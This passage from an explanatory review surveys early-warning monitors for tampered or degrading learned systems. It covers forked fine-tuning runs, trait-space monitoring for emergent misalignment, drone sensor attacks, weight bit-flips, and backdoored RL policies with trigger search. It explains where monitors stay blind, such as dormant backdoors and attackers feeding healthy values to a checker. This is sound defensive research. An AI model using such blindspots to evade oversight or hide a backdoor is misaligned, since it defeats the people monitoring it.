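Both medians are detection delays. The study set no reward threshold for visible degradation, so the closest measure of lead time is the gap between the monitor's alarm and the reward alarm. Subtracting the medians (184 − 42 = 142 windows) doesn't give that gap, because they describe different sets of trials. The reward alarm went off in only 74 of the 168 trials, fewer than half, so a median over all trials would fall on one with no alarm. The 184 must therefore come from those 74 trials, while the monitor's 42 comes from 150. In the 94 trials without a reward alarm, the agent may have lost little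 or no reward, and lead time is undefined.

The monitor also had more chances to raise an alarm by luck. About 36,000 steps follow the change, enough for 120 non-overlapping windows. If a healthy signal is normally distributed, each window has a 0.27 per cent chance of falling outside the limits, so one signal would cross them at least once in about 28 per cent of healthy runs. Four unrelated signals would do so in about 73 per cent. The four signals here are related, so the figure for the group probably lies between the two. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no separate false-alarm test on held-out unperturbed data.

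However, chance can't explain how quickly the monitor alarmed. By the same arithmetic, four unrelated signals have about a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm in the first 42 windows, but the monitor had alarmed in about 45 per cent of all trials by then. The interaction signals probably do respond to these changes, but the size of their advantage is uncertain. Because reward is one signal instead of four, it could have used tighter limits, of 2.55 standard deviations, with the same total false-alarm rate per window. With a single interaction signal, the advantage in median delay falls from 4.4 times to about 2.5 times.

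The monitor's advantage also varied with the training algorithm. For agents trained with SAC, the change shifted the interaction signals by 0.93 to 1.02 standard deviations on average and reward by 0.60. For agents trained with PPO, the signals and reward all shifted by about 0.5, so the monitor's advantage came from combining four signals. Plain average reward is also a weak baseline on this robot, as Greenberg and Mannor's weighted test showed.

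In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, a companion paper on the same trials, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) claim that disruption is detectable "even before returns degrade". The trials show only that the disturbance becomes noticeable in the interaction signals sooner than the loss becomes noticeable in the reward. They don't show detection before the loss begins, because each change started at full strength in episode 15, so any loss of reward started then too.

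The companion paper also describes leaving agents with unstable baselines out of the detection rates, but the 168 trials equal 21 agents times eight changes, which suggests that none were left out. If any were, the rates exclude the agents most likely to cause false alarms.

### Forked training runs compared with held-out loss

Wang tested early warning during fine-tuning, with a design that fixes the moment of change. For each of three random seeds, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, trains for 300 healthy steps on Dolly, a public set of instructions and answers. The experiment then saves the weights and the optimiser's state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps). From this one checkpoint it continues in four ways, each for another 600 steps:

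- with no change
- with fifteen times the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update
- with only eight training examples, repeated over and over
- with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at eight times the learning rate

None of the changes was an attack, but someone with access to the training script or the data could make any of them.

The branches share their entire history up to the fork, so any later difference comes from the change or from randomness in later training. If the runs had used different settings from step 0, there would have been no change to detect. A detector would only have had to tell two groups of runs apart, which is easier and would not measure detection delay.

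Every ten steps, Wang measured the loss on 256 fixed held-out text sequences, along with five statistics of the model's internal representations. Each statistic had one CUSUM test for rises and another for falls, and an alarm from any of the ten tests counted. The thresholds for each seed came from the healthy branches of the other two seeds. The limit on the loss was three standard deviations above its mean in those same branches.

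| Branch | First alarm (steps after the fork) | Loss crosses its limit | Lead time for the three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Maths problems | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460 and 450 (all false) | Never | – |

The alarm came before the loss crossed its limit in only one of nine cases, and then by a single measurement. It came at the same time in two cases and later in six, and the median alarm was 10 steps late. The detector also raised a false alarm on every held-out healthy branch, while the loss limit raised none. A stricter threshold would have prevented some of those false alarms but could only have delayed the other alarms.

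The false alarms came partly from differences between healthy seeds. At the fork, one statistic, RankMe, was 814.2 for one seed and about 813 for the two seeds used to set its threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that is a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations. The CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from each standardized reading, so the total grew by about 1.9 per measurement. The thresholds started at about 12, which the total would reach in six or seven measurements at that rate, and the false alarm came at step 60. By the earlier calculation, ten tests require 199 healthy runs, and this experiment had two.

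Wang then measured each statistic as a change from its own value at the fork, which removes the offset between seeds. This eliminated the false alarm on that seed, but the other two healthy branches still set off alarms, at steps 140 and 240. It also eliminated the only lead over the loss. This version gives weaker evidence because Wang tried it after the first results were known.

### A health signal that rose with damage

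RankMe estimates how many directions a model's internal representations use. It takes the singular values σ_k of the matrix of representations, which measure how strongly the data extends along each direction, and computes

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σσ_j

RankMe would be 1,024 if all 1,024 directions in this model had equal weight, and 1 if a single direction had all the weight. Researchers who train vision models treat a fall in RankMe as a sign of damage, because their models usually fail by collapsing onto a few directions.

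In separate runs of 1,000 steps, training on eight repeated examples raised held-out loss by 75 per cent, from 2.53 to 4.43. A version of RankMe that first subtracts the average representation rose from 812.6 to 877.9, so an operator who watched only for falls would have rated the most damaged model the healthiest. With the high learning rate this version fell, so an alarm triggered only by rises would have missed that damage.

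In the forked runs with a high learning rate, the original RankMe, which doesn't subtract the average, rose for two seeds out of three, while the version that subtracts it fell for all three. Two teams could therefore both monitor "RankMe" and see opposite trends in the same run. Testing for both rises and falls deals with this but doubles the number of tests. The direction of the change also gives the operator a clue to the cause, since repeated data pushed the statistic up and the high learning rate pushed it down.

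### Internal traits compared with behaviour

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured lead time relative to a language model's outputs in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This could happen to a company that fine-tunes a support model on public web pages if someone planted such examples there.

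The monitor uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (accepting human correction). For each trait t, the researchers gave the original model prompts that expressed the trait and prompts that contradicted it. The difference between the average internal activations gave a direction d_t of length 1. At each checkpoint k they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations to get h_k, and computed how far the model had moved along each direction:

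Δs_t = (h_k − h_0) · d_t

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. An alarm sounds when the predicted rate exceeds 6 per cent. The output measure is the actual rate, with the same 6 per cent limit. To find it, the researchers asked the model 72 questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

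The random forest was fitted on 48 training runs and tested on 36 others, which covered four models, three new datasets and three seeds. All the runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights. The actual rate crossed 6 per cent in 24 of the test runs. The alarm came at the same checkpoint in 16 of these, earlier in four and later in four. The median lead was zero and the mean 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. These figures would fit three early alarms one checkpoint ahead, one two ahead, and all four late alarms one behind.

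The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 12 runs that stayed safe. Scoring each checkpoint separately counts every early warning as an error.

A median lead of zero is expected, because the random forest learned to predict the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint and its alarm has the same limit as the rate. An accurate prediction therefore crosses the limit when the rate does. Training the forest to predict the rate twenty steps ahead, or setting its alarm below 6 per cent, might give some lead but also more false alarms.

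Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide when to run the full test, which takes more work because it requires 72 generated answers, each graded twice. Running the monitor more often than the full test can provide lead time. Suppose a company runs the full test every 50 steps and the monitor every 10. If the monitor detects the crossing at the right checkpoint, it does so 0 to 40 steps before the next full test, or 20 on average.

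The monitor needs examples of damage as well as healthy runs. When the researchers removed nearly all the dangerous examples for three of the four models, it missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints overall. Its timing also depends on how fast the model changes. The activations shifted over roughly 60 steps with LoRA, but within 10 when training changed all the weights, which leaves almost no time to give a warning between checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden backdoors to future work.

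### Why the three studies disagree

One possible explanation is noise in the output measure. Reward in HalfCheetah fluctuates so much that more than half of the changes never pushed it past three standard deviations. Held-out loss in the forked runs was about 2.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so it crossed its limit almost as soon as anything changed.

The maths branch provides a way to test this. When choosing how severe to make that change, Wang used a second, looser limit on the same loss, set 0.30 above the healthy branch of the same seed. A limit of three standard deviations would have been about that loose if the loss had been ten times noisier.

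| Seed | Alarm | Loss crosses the tight limit | Lead time | Loss crosses the loose limit | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | −10 | 220 | +200 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | −20 | 190 | +160 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | −50 | 220 | +160 |

The same alarms on the same runs are late when judged against the tight limit and 160 to 200 steps early against the loose one. A noisy loss would therefore have turned a negative result into a positive one with no improvement in the detector.

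Noise is only part of the explanation, because the misalignment rate is noisy too. If a model's true rate is 6 per cent, the rate measured on 72 questions has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The trait monitor still had no lead, partly because it was trained to match the misalignment rate. That rate also rose quickly in many runs and soon stood out from its noise.

More generally, the detection delay depends on how far a signal shifts relative to its own noise. By the CUSUM approximation from the previous section, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that ratio when false alarms are rare. In SAC agents, the interaction signals shift by roughly 1.0 standard deviation and reward by roughly 0.6, so the interaction signals need only about a third as many readings. In the maths branch, the loss ended about 44 standard deviations above its healthy level,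 so no other signal could have been much faster.

Researchers also choose how fast the damage develops. In trial runs, a learning rate of 25 or 40 times the normal value ruined the model within 25 steps, leaving no time for a useful warning, while at 8 times the model recovered. Wang chose 15 times because it caused damage over a measurable period. The results of all these experiments therefore apply to damage of a particular speed and size, and someone tampering with a run could choose a different speed or size.

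Whether a run's output got worse can depend on the measure used. In the maths branch, the loss on maths problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10 while the loss on Dolly text worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. A team that wanted a better maths model might accept this trade, but a company running a support model would call it damage. Training loss, which many teams already record, was a poor guide to misalignment. A monitor based on it missed 47 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints used to test the trait monitor. The trait monitor would probably have shown a long lead time if training loss had been the output measure.

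Early warning should work best when a feedback loop hides slowly growing damage, as it does with the pump. None of the three studies tested this. The HalfCheetah agents act in a feedback loop and may compensate for a little noise, but the changes tested on them began at full strength and did not grow.

### A fair comparison with the output

The looser limit lengthened the detector's lead time, but it did the same for an alarm on the loss itself. In the maths branch, a loss alarm set at the tight limit would have come 210, 180 and 210 steps before the loss reached the loose limit, compared with 200, 160 and 160 steps for the detector.

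A fairer figure is the detector's head start over the best available alarm on the output:

head start = time of the output alarm − time of the detector's alarm

Choosing a loose limit for visible degradation can't inflate the head start, because the moment of degradation cancels out. In the maths branch, the head start is −10, −20 and −50 steps. The head start shows whether the extra detector is worth having, but an operator still needs the lead time to know whether there is time to react.

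The detector and the output alarm need the same false-alarm rate per healthy run, and they should use the same kind of rule. If the detector accumulates evidence with a CUSUM, the output alarm should too. If the detector combines four signals, the output alarm should be allowed as many false alarms as the four signals together. The output measure also has to be independent of whatever was tampered with. If the car's speed reading is falsified, for example, the engineer needs the true speed, which a simulator can supply.

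An engineer can also apply the forked design to the car by simulating a healthy drive for 20 minutes, saving the complete simulation state, and continuing it once with the original network and once with an altered one, on the same road and with the same sensor noise. Any difference between the two drives then comes from the alteration. Repeating this from many different healthy drives matters more than testing many alterations from one drive. The nine cases in the language-model experiment came from only three starting points, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent cases.

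As with detection delay, runs without an alarm have to stay in the count. Suppose 20 tampered drives degrade, and the detector gives 10 minutes' warning on 12 of them and no alarm on the other 8. Reporting an average lead of 10 minutes leaves out the 8 drives without an alarm. If the driver needs 2 minutes to stop safely, it is more useful to report that 12 of 20 drives had enough warning. Drives with an alarm but no degradation have no lead time and belong in a separate count.

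### When the length of a run gives the answer away

Some early-warning results depend on information that is available only after the run ends. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues found this problem in their own tests of robot controllers that follow written instructions. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds and otherwise runs it to a step limit. Successful episodes had a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28. The number of planning steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

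This affects any detector that scores an episode by its highest value, because a longer episode has more chances to reach a high value. Suppose the detector produces pure noise, independent from step to step. If a successful episode has 13 values and a failed one has 28, each of the 41 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the failed episode gets the higher score with probability 28/41, or 68 per cent, and the detector seems to predict failure even though it is useless.

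Li and colleagues compared four detectors, first on whole episodes and then on only the first five planning steps, which every episode reached.

| Signal | AUROC, whole episode | AUROC, first five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between actions for reworded instructions | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Disagreement between actions for slightly altered images | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Disagreement when noise is added inside the network | 1.000 | 0.539 |
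| Inconsistency between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

With a fixed length, none of the four was clearly better than chance. But only 14 of the 500 episodes failed, so the test could have missed a weak signal. The researchers repeated it on a harder version with 51 failures, and at each step compared only the episodes that were still running. Those episodes had all lasted equally long, so length couldn't help predict failure.

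Disagreement over reworded instructions gave an AUROC of about 0.60 to 0.62 at each of the first seven steps, while the other signals were at chance. Over the first five steps together, catching 80 per cent of failures meant false alarms on 67.5 per cent of successes. By about step 12, noise inside the network and inconsistency between plans did better, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79. By then the easy successes had finished, so the comparison was between failures and unusually slow successes.

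Training runs can have the same problem in reverse. If a company stops damaged runs early and lets healthy ones finish, the healthy runs have more checkpoints and so more chances to set off a false alarm, which makes a detector look worse than it is. Comparing all runs up to the same step removes this difference in the number of checkpoints.

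## Detecting tampered sensors, weights and policies in learned controllers

Early warning is most promising when damage grows slowly inside a feedback loop, a case researchers have tested on a simulated drone. Other tampering leaves less time, since a single flipped bit in a stored weight can ruin a network's next output and a backdoored policy can fail one step after its trigger appears.

### Slow attacks on a drone's sensors and timing

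*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates a quadrotor flying on PX4, an open-source autopilot. Some flights had a small, steadily growing error in the accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and others had short, irregular delays in the control loop. PX4 follows conventional hand-written control rules, so the results are evidence about feedback loops in general and only indirectly about learned controllers.

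The detector uses a simple model f of the drone's motion. At each step the model predicts the next state from the current state x and the commands u, and the detector averages the size of the error over the last k steps:

D_t = ‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t)‖

S_t = average of the last k values of D

The alarm sounds when S is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its mean for healthy flights. Over 20 healthy flights, the mean was 0.016 and the standard deviation was 0.006, so the limit is 0.031.

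With the growing sensor error, the alarm came on average 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable, while the median position error was still below 0.12 metres. With the delays, the alarm came 5.1 seconds before visible instability. Lead times ranged from 4.9 to 7.3 seconds across hovering, slow movement and flying between waypoints. That is long enough for software to switch the drone to a safe mode, but probably too short for a person to work out what is wrong.

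The size of the lead time is uncertain. Ganiuly and colleagues give no numerical limit for visible instability, and the pump example showed how much the lead time depends on that limit. Their introduction also describes an alarm after about 12 seconds and a clear tracking error only near 40 seconds, which would make the lead time about 28 seconds, four times the figure in the results.

The evidence on false alarms is thin too. The detector never alarmed on the 20 healthy flights, some of which included aggressive manoeuvres, but Ganiuly and colleagues do not describe testing it on healthy flights that were not used to set the limit. Even if all 20 had been held out, zero alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 14 per cent per flight, with 95 per cent confidence.

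The detector takes its "observed" state from the autopilot's estimate, which has already absorbed the false readings. This limits how well it can detect a sensor error that has stopped growing. In the earlier Kalman filter example, 5 per cent of a steady sensor error remained in the residual because F was 0.99. With F = 1, where the plant accumulates its inputs, the same formula gives a residual of zero. Robot-arm joints behave much like this once the controller has compensated for their dynamics, and Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2026), in *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, note that a constant sensor bias is then detectable only while it sets in.

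### When an attacker supplies everything the agent sees

A learned controller may have no model of the plant from which to compute a residual. *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks* (Rani, 2023) instead derives a residual from what the controller learned about rewards. It assumes the attacker has taken over both the command and feedback channels, so the real system follows the attacker's commands while the agent receives invented feedback based on the attacker's own model of the system.

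The agent has learned an estimate Q̂(x,u) of the total future reward from taking action u in state x. In a healthy system this should equal, on average, the reward received now plus the discounted value of the next state x′. The residual is the difference:

d = Q̂(x,u) − r − γ·V̂(x′)

Here r is the reward, V̂(x′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A single value of d is mostly noise, so the detector averages d separately for each state-action pair and raises an alarm if the largest average exceeds a threshold.

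If the agent's estimates are wrong by at most ε, the healthy averages settle within (1 + γ)ε of zero. Rani proves that the detector can guarantee detection without false alarms only if

δ·φ ≥ 2(1 + γ)·ε

Here δ measures how inaccurate the attacker's model is, and φ is γ times the standard deviation of the state values, so φ is large when some states are much better than others. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent's error ε is 0.5 and the state values have a standard deviation of 10. Then φ is 9, the right-hand side is 1.9, and δ has to be at least 0.21. If more training cuts the agent's error to 0.1, δ only has to be about 0.04. A better-trained agent can therefore detect fake readings from a more accurate model. No agent can detect them if the model is perfect, because they have the same distribution as real readings.

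The condition is hard to check in practice because the defender has to set the threshold by assuming a minimum error in an unknown attacker's model. The guarantee also holds only as the number of visits to each state and action grows without limit, so it gives no bound on detection delay. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions. For the car, an engineer might sort speeds into 50 bands and throttle settings into 10, which would give 500 combinations, each with its own average, and the car would rarely visit some of them.

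Hafez and colleagues did measure detection delays on neural controllers, but their disturbances were closer to faults than to tampering.

### Flipped bits in stored weights

Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a monitor, described in *TERMon*, for neural networks whose stored weights may change while they are running. It checks whether the network's behaviour stays within its usual range. They tested it on an image classifier with about 600,000 weights, which sorts small pictures into ten classes with 84.0 per cent accuracy. Controllers that steer by camera rely on similar networks, though the classifier itself is not a controller.

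The monitor computes eight numbers for each picture. Two describe the input (its mean and its spread), three describe activity inside the network, and three describe how confident the answer is. For each of the ten classes, the researchers used 50,000 healthy pictures to set a range for each number, so that only 0.125 per cent of healthy pictures would fall outside it. The monitor flags a picture if any number is out of range, so the eight checks together should flag at most about 1 per cent of healthy pictures. On 8,000 new pictures with the undamaged network, it flagged 1.03 per cent.

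They then flipped random bits in the stored 32-bit floating-point weights. In each of three random sequences, the flips accumulated, and they tested the network after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips, giving 18 damaged networks in total.

| Sequence | Last test with accuracy intact | First test with heavy loss | Accuracy lost there (points) | Pictures flagged there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 flips | 50 flips | 49.6 | 66.6% |
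| 2 | 1 flip | 10 flips | 72.7 | 100% |
| 3 | 200 flips | 500 flips | 73.7 | 100% |

Eight of the 18 networks lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 1.0 to 1.1 per cent of their pictures, the same as for a healthy network. The other ten lost between 49.6 and 73.7 points, and the monitor flagged 66.5 to 100 per cent of their pictures, averaging 88.1 per cent. That average is the share of pictures flagged, not the share of damaged networks detected. It comes from only three independent sequences, because the later networks in each sequence contain the earlier flips.

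The prototype raises an alarm when two of the last three pictures are flagged. Even the least conspicuous harmful network triggers it within twelve pictures with at least 99 per cent probability. The alarm is prompt, but it doesn't give early warning, because the network had already lost most of its accuracy when it processed the first of those pictures. It still helps an operator, because nobody supplies the correct answers for pictures a deployed classifier sees, and the loss of accuracy could otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

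In a control loop, the plant's inertia might allow an alarm to sound shortly before performance visibly degrades. Suppose the car's damaged network opens the throttle fully, and the car gains 3 km/h every second. Its tracking error would reach 5 km/h after about 1.7 seconds. Twelve readings take 1.2 seconds, so the alarm would come about half a second earlier. This is only an illustration, since the experiment included no control loop.

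The experiment also leaves out moderate damage. None of the 18 networks lost between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so the results don't show how the monitor would respond to a network that lost five points.

The two-of-three rule raises too many false alarms for long use. If healthy pictures are flagged independently at a rate of 1.03 per cent, it raises a false alarm about once in 4,800 pictures, or every eight minutes at ten pictures a second. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags in six pictures would reduce this to once in 9.2 million pictures, or less than once every ten days, and would still catch the least conspicuous harmful network within twelve pictures 93.6 per cent of the time. But successive frames from a car's camera look much alike, so one odd scene could produce several flags in a row. They say that choosing a rule for deployment requires testing on healthy pictures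 in their natural order.

Random bit flips are a better model of a memory fault than of an attacker who chooses which weights to change. The most damaging ones hit the exponent of a floating-point number and turn an ordinary weight into an enormous one, which pushes activity in the network far out of range. In a version with 8-bit floating-point weights, all five harmful cases involved a weight that had become "not a number", which a much simpler test would find. With 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights, even 500 random flips barely changed the accuracy, so the researchers could not test detection on those versions. They leave targeted flips to future work. An attacker who changed the car's weights slightly to make it drive 3 km/h too fast might not push any of the eight numbers out of range.

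The monitor does poorly on most unfamiliar or altered inputs, which matters for detecting tampered cameras. It flagged 13.6 per cent of photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes, and 1.3 and 16.1 per cent of pictures altered by two standard methods for fooling classifiers. It did well only when the contrast was severely reduced, flagging 76.2 per cent, because that alteration directly changes the spread of the input.

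Low rates like these can still be useful if the tampering lasts, because a CUSUM test adds up evidence over many pictures, whereas a detector has only one chance to flag a single altered picture. If tampering raises the flag rate from 1.03 to 13.6 per cent, the test gains an average of about 0.23 nats of evidence per picture. By Lorden's formula, with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 pictures, detection then takes about 40 pictures if the flags are independent.

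### Checking behaviour and checking files

A hash of the weights would have changed at the first flip in all three sequences. In the third sequence, accuracy was still intact after 200 flips, so a hash check after every flip would have raised the alarm at least 199 flips before the heavy loss. When damage accumulates, the hash check detects it earlier than the behaviour monitor, which responds only once the damage affects the output.

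Sateesan and Dushku argue that this sensitivity can be a drawback, because reloading the model on a satellite or a remote sensor after every harmless flip may not be worthwhile. Their argument is reasonable for flips caused by radiation or ageing memory, but weaker where tampering is a concern, because a harmless deliberate change still shows that someone can write to the weights. An operator can also record the alarm and repair the weights without stopping the system. RADAR, for example, compares checksums of groups of weights with stored values while the network runs, and sets the weights to zero in any group that doesn't match.

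The check has to read the copy of the weights the network is using. A flipped bit in working memory leaves the file on disk unchanged, so a hash taken at start-up will miss it. The car's 4,481 weights take up 18 kilobytes, and a processor can hash them in well under a millisecond, between one throttle command and the next. A robot model with seven billion weights takes up at least 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and hashing it may take tens of seconds. A behaviour monitor can help guard against tampering between checks.

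| Change | Hash of the weights in memory | Behaviour monitor such as TERMon |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips that do no harm | Alarm at the next check | Silent, apart from its usual false alarms |
| Bit flips that wreck the output | Alarm at the next check | Alarm within about twelve pictures |
| Clean weights replaced by a backdoored version | Alarm at the next check | Probably silent until the trigger |
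| Backdoor present before anyone took the hash | Silent | Probably silent until the trigger |
| Altered camera pictures | Silent | Flags between about 1% and 76% of them, depending on the alteration |

Both checks need protection too. TERMon's decision circuit runs on separate hardware and reaches a decision in two clock cycles, but in the prototype the ordinary processor still computes the eight numbers. An attacker who controlled that processor could send the circuit healthy values, a case the researchers exclude from their threat model. The program that compares hashes has the same weakness if it runs on the computer it is checking.

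### Policies that behave normally until a trigger

In *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and NIST compared clean agents with agents that had been given a backdoor during training. They trained both kinds on several simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding squares of lava. In another, it has to remember an object and later choose the matching one.

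| Task | Clean agents: success | Backdoored agents, no trigger: success | Backdoored agents, trigger present: hidden behaviour occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava in a line | 98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Lava in random places | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Matching an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An operator who tested these agents without the trigger would see no sign of the backdoor in their success rates. This is partly a result of selection, since the researchers analysed only agents that had learned the task, and many training runs failed to produce one. But an attacker would also discard failed runs and supply a working agent, so the selected agents are the relevant ones for judging the threat.

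Controllers with only a few numbers can also hide a backdoor. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues studied cruise control and lane keeping with conventional formulas, such as the three-term rule in the earlier cruise-control example, whose gains came from recorded data. Their design requirements included keeping the car safe in normal driving. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored cruise control crashed every time, while a clean controller never did. A program that searches for crashes found only one in 30 trials.

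Residuals can't reveal a dormant backdoor, and the formula for detection delay confirms this. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, write a backdoored policy as two policies joined together:

π(s) = π_win(s) in normal states, and π_fail(s) in triggered states

While the system stays in normal states, the policy acts as π_win, so the CUSUM test's f₁ equals f₀. Each reading adds log 1 = 0 to the total, so the evidence per reading, I, is zero and Lorden's delay, log γ / I, is infinite. Collecting more data doesn't help, and lowering the threshold only adds false alarms.

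Real backdoored agents don't match a clean agent exactly. In the lava tasks, for example, their average rewards differed from those of clean agents by at most 0.01. But two clean agents trained from different random initial weights also differ, so a detection threshold has to allow for that.

A detector that looks for unusual inputs may not help at the moment of the trigger either. Ashcraft and colleagues concentrate on triggers made from things the agent normally encounters, such as a particular arrangement of lava squares, where neither a single square nor a group of them is unusual. The remaining option is a residual on the controller's commands, which can react only after the hidden behaviour has started. How much time that leaves depends on the task. An agent standing next to lava can fail in one step, whereas in competitive games, as Chen and colleagues point out, the effect of a trigger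 often builds up over many steps.

### Searching for the trigger before deployment

The alternative is to look for the trigger while the policy is still in a simulator. Chen and colleagues treat this as a planning problem. Their program, Plan2Cleanse, plays the part of an opponent or of the environment, and looks for the sequence of actions that makes the agent under test do worst. It scores a sequence by the agent's rewards R with the sign reversed:

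score = Σ γ^(t−1) · (−R_t)

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible action sequences, simulating many continuations and returning most often to the promising ones. At each point it sometimes picks a random action from the whole range, and otherwise picks one close to the best found so far. It replays the highest-scoring sequences to confirm that they reliably make the agent fail. The program needs to query the policy but does not need its weights or training data.

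Chen and colleagues report a detection success rate above 99 per cent for a simulated humanoid robot. In a simulated mobile network with a deliberately inconspicuous backdoor, their method raised the success rate by more than 61.4 percentage points. After deployment, when the system meets an action close to a trigger already found, a short search picks a safer response. This raised the agent's win rate in the humanoid contest from 35 to 53 per cent.

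Unlike a residual, the search can give a warning before the trigger has appeared in service. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers, so it cannot show that a policy is clean. In the object-matching task, one trigger was a pattern of nine squares, each in one of six colours, which allows 6⁹ ≈ 10 million patterns. A tester who tried 10,000 random patterns would have a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. A guided search does better if a nearly correct trigger already makes the agent do slightly worse, but not if only the exact pattern has any effect, because every wrong guess then scores the same.

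The crash search on the backdoored cruise control shows how much such a search can depend on luck. If each trial has a one-in-thirty chance of producing a crash, an engineer who runs 30 trials will see no crashes about 36 per cent of the time.

The program can raise false alarms because it counts any sequence that makes the agent fail as a trigger, and a clean agent may also lose to a clever enough opponent. Chen and colleagues check that the backdoored agents don't fail without a trigger, which rules out agents that are unreliable in general. An operator would also want to know how often the same search finds a losing sequence against clean agents. That rate matters more if an alarm means accusing a supplier of tampering than if the operator plans to repair any serious weakness, whatever its origin.

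### Warnings of failures that nobody caused

Many studies of early warning in learned controllers concern ordinary failure. For example, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies changes in the camera image, with no attacker. The table compares this study with the others.

| Study | What changed | Deliberate tampering? | System |
|---|---|---|---|
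| Ganiuly and colleagues | Growing sensor error, control delays | Yes, simulated | Conventional autopilot |
| Rani | Invented feedback | Yes, in a proof | Learned controller |
| Sateesan and Dushku | Random bit flips | A stand-in for it | Image classifier |
| Ashcraft and colleagues | Backdoor from training | Yes | Learned controllers |
| Burbano and colleagues | Backdoor from poisoned data | Yes | Conventional formulas tuned on data |
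| Chen and colleagues | Backdoor | Yes | Learned controllers |
| Mahato and Ren | Covered, shifted or recoloured pictures | No | Learned controller |

The table's only measured lead times for detecting tampering come from the drone, which had no learned controller. Results on natural failure are relevant to the other systems only if tampering produces similar signals.

OpenVLA is a seven-billion-weight vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. Mahato and Ren ran it on five simulated tasks and covered part of the picture with a black rectangle, which cut its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. They recorded the network's activations at every step and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within the failed episodes, the classifier ranked those steps above earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much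 the robot's actions varied under small changes to the picture scored 0.496, no better than guessing. When they shifted the picture instead of covering it, the classifier's AUROC was 0.689.

The classifier gives too many warnings for an operator to use as it stands. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of scores from undisturbed episodes fell below it, the classifier gave 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these may have been right, since the robot also failed in 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes in the main comparison, but an operator would soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounds three times per task. Sateesan and Dushku also found that a score can rank cases fairly well and still detect few of them at a low false-alarm rate. One of their eight measures separated normal pictures from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.836, but it caught only 2.8 per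 cent of the house numbers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per picture.

The 0.972 is doubtful as a measure of how well the classifier predicts failures. Mahato and Ren trained and tested it on episodes with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they describe the result as separating past data rather than prediction. The classifier may also have learned to tell how far an episode had run, because when an episode fails by reaching its time limit, the steps before the failure are always its last ones. Mahato and Ren call for a test on new starting positions and seeds, with the threshold set on separate undisturbed episodes.

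Even a classifier that passed that test might miss a backdoor. A robot with a covered camera fumbles, so the classifier learns to recognize the activations that accompany fumbling. But a robot whose backdoor makes it put an object in the wrong bin may still move smoothly, and its activations could resemble those of a successful run.

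## Detecting poisoned data and altered training runs

A robot with a backdoor can move smoothly while doing the wrong thing, so it makes sense to look for tampering earlier, during data collection or training. A developer can screen the data before training, monitor the training run, and compare the finished model with the starting model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be resilient to manipulated datasets and model poisoning, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

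### Scoring new data before training

To screen new data, a developer needs a reference model trained only on trusted data, which is used to score each new example. For a language model, the score can be the example's loss, the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. Text that the model gives low probability has a high loss. For a controller's logs, the score can be a residual, such as the gap between the speed recorded in a car's log and the speed the reference model predicts.

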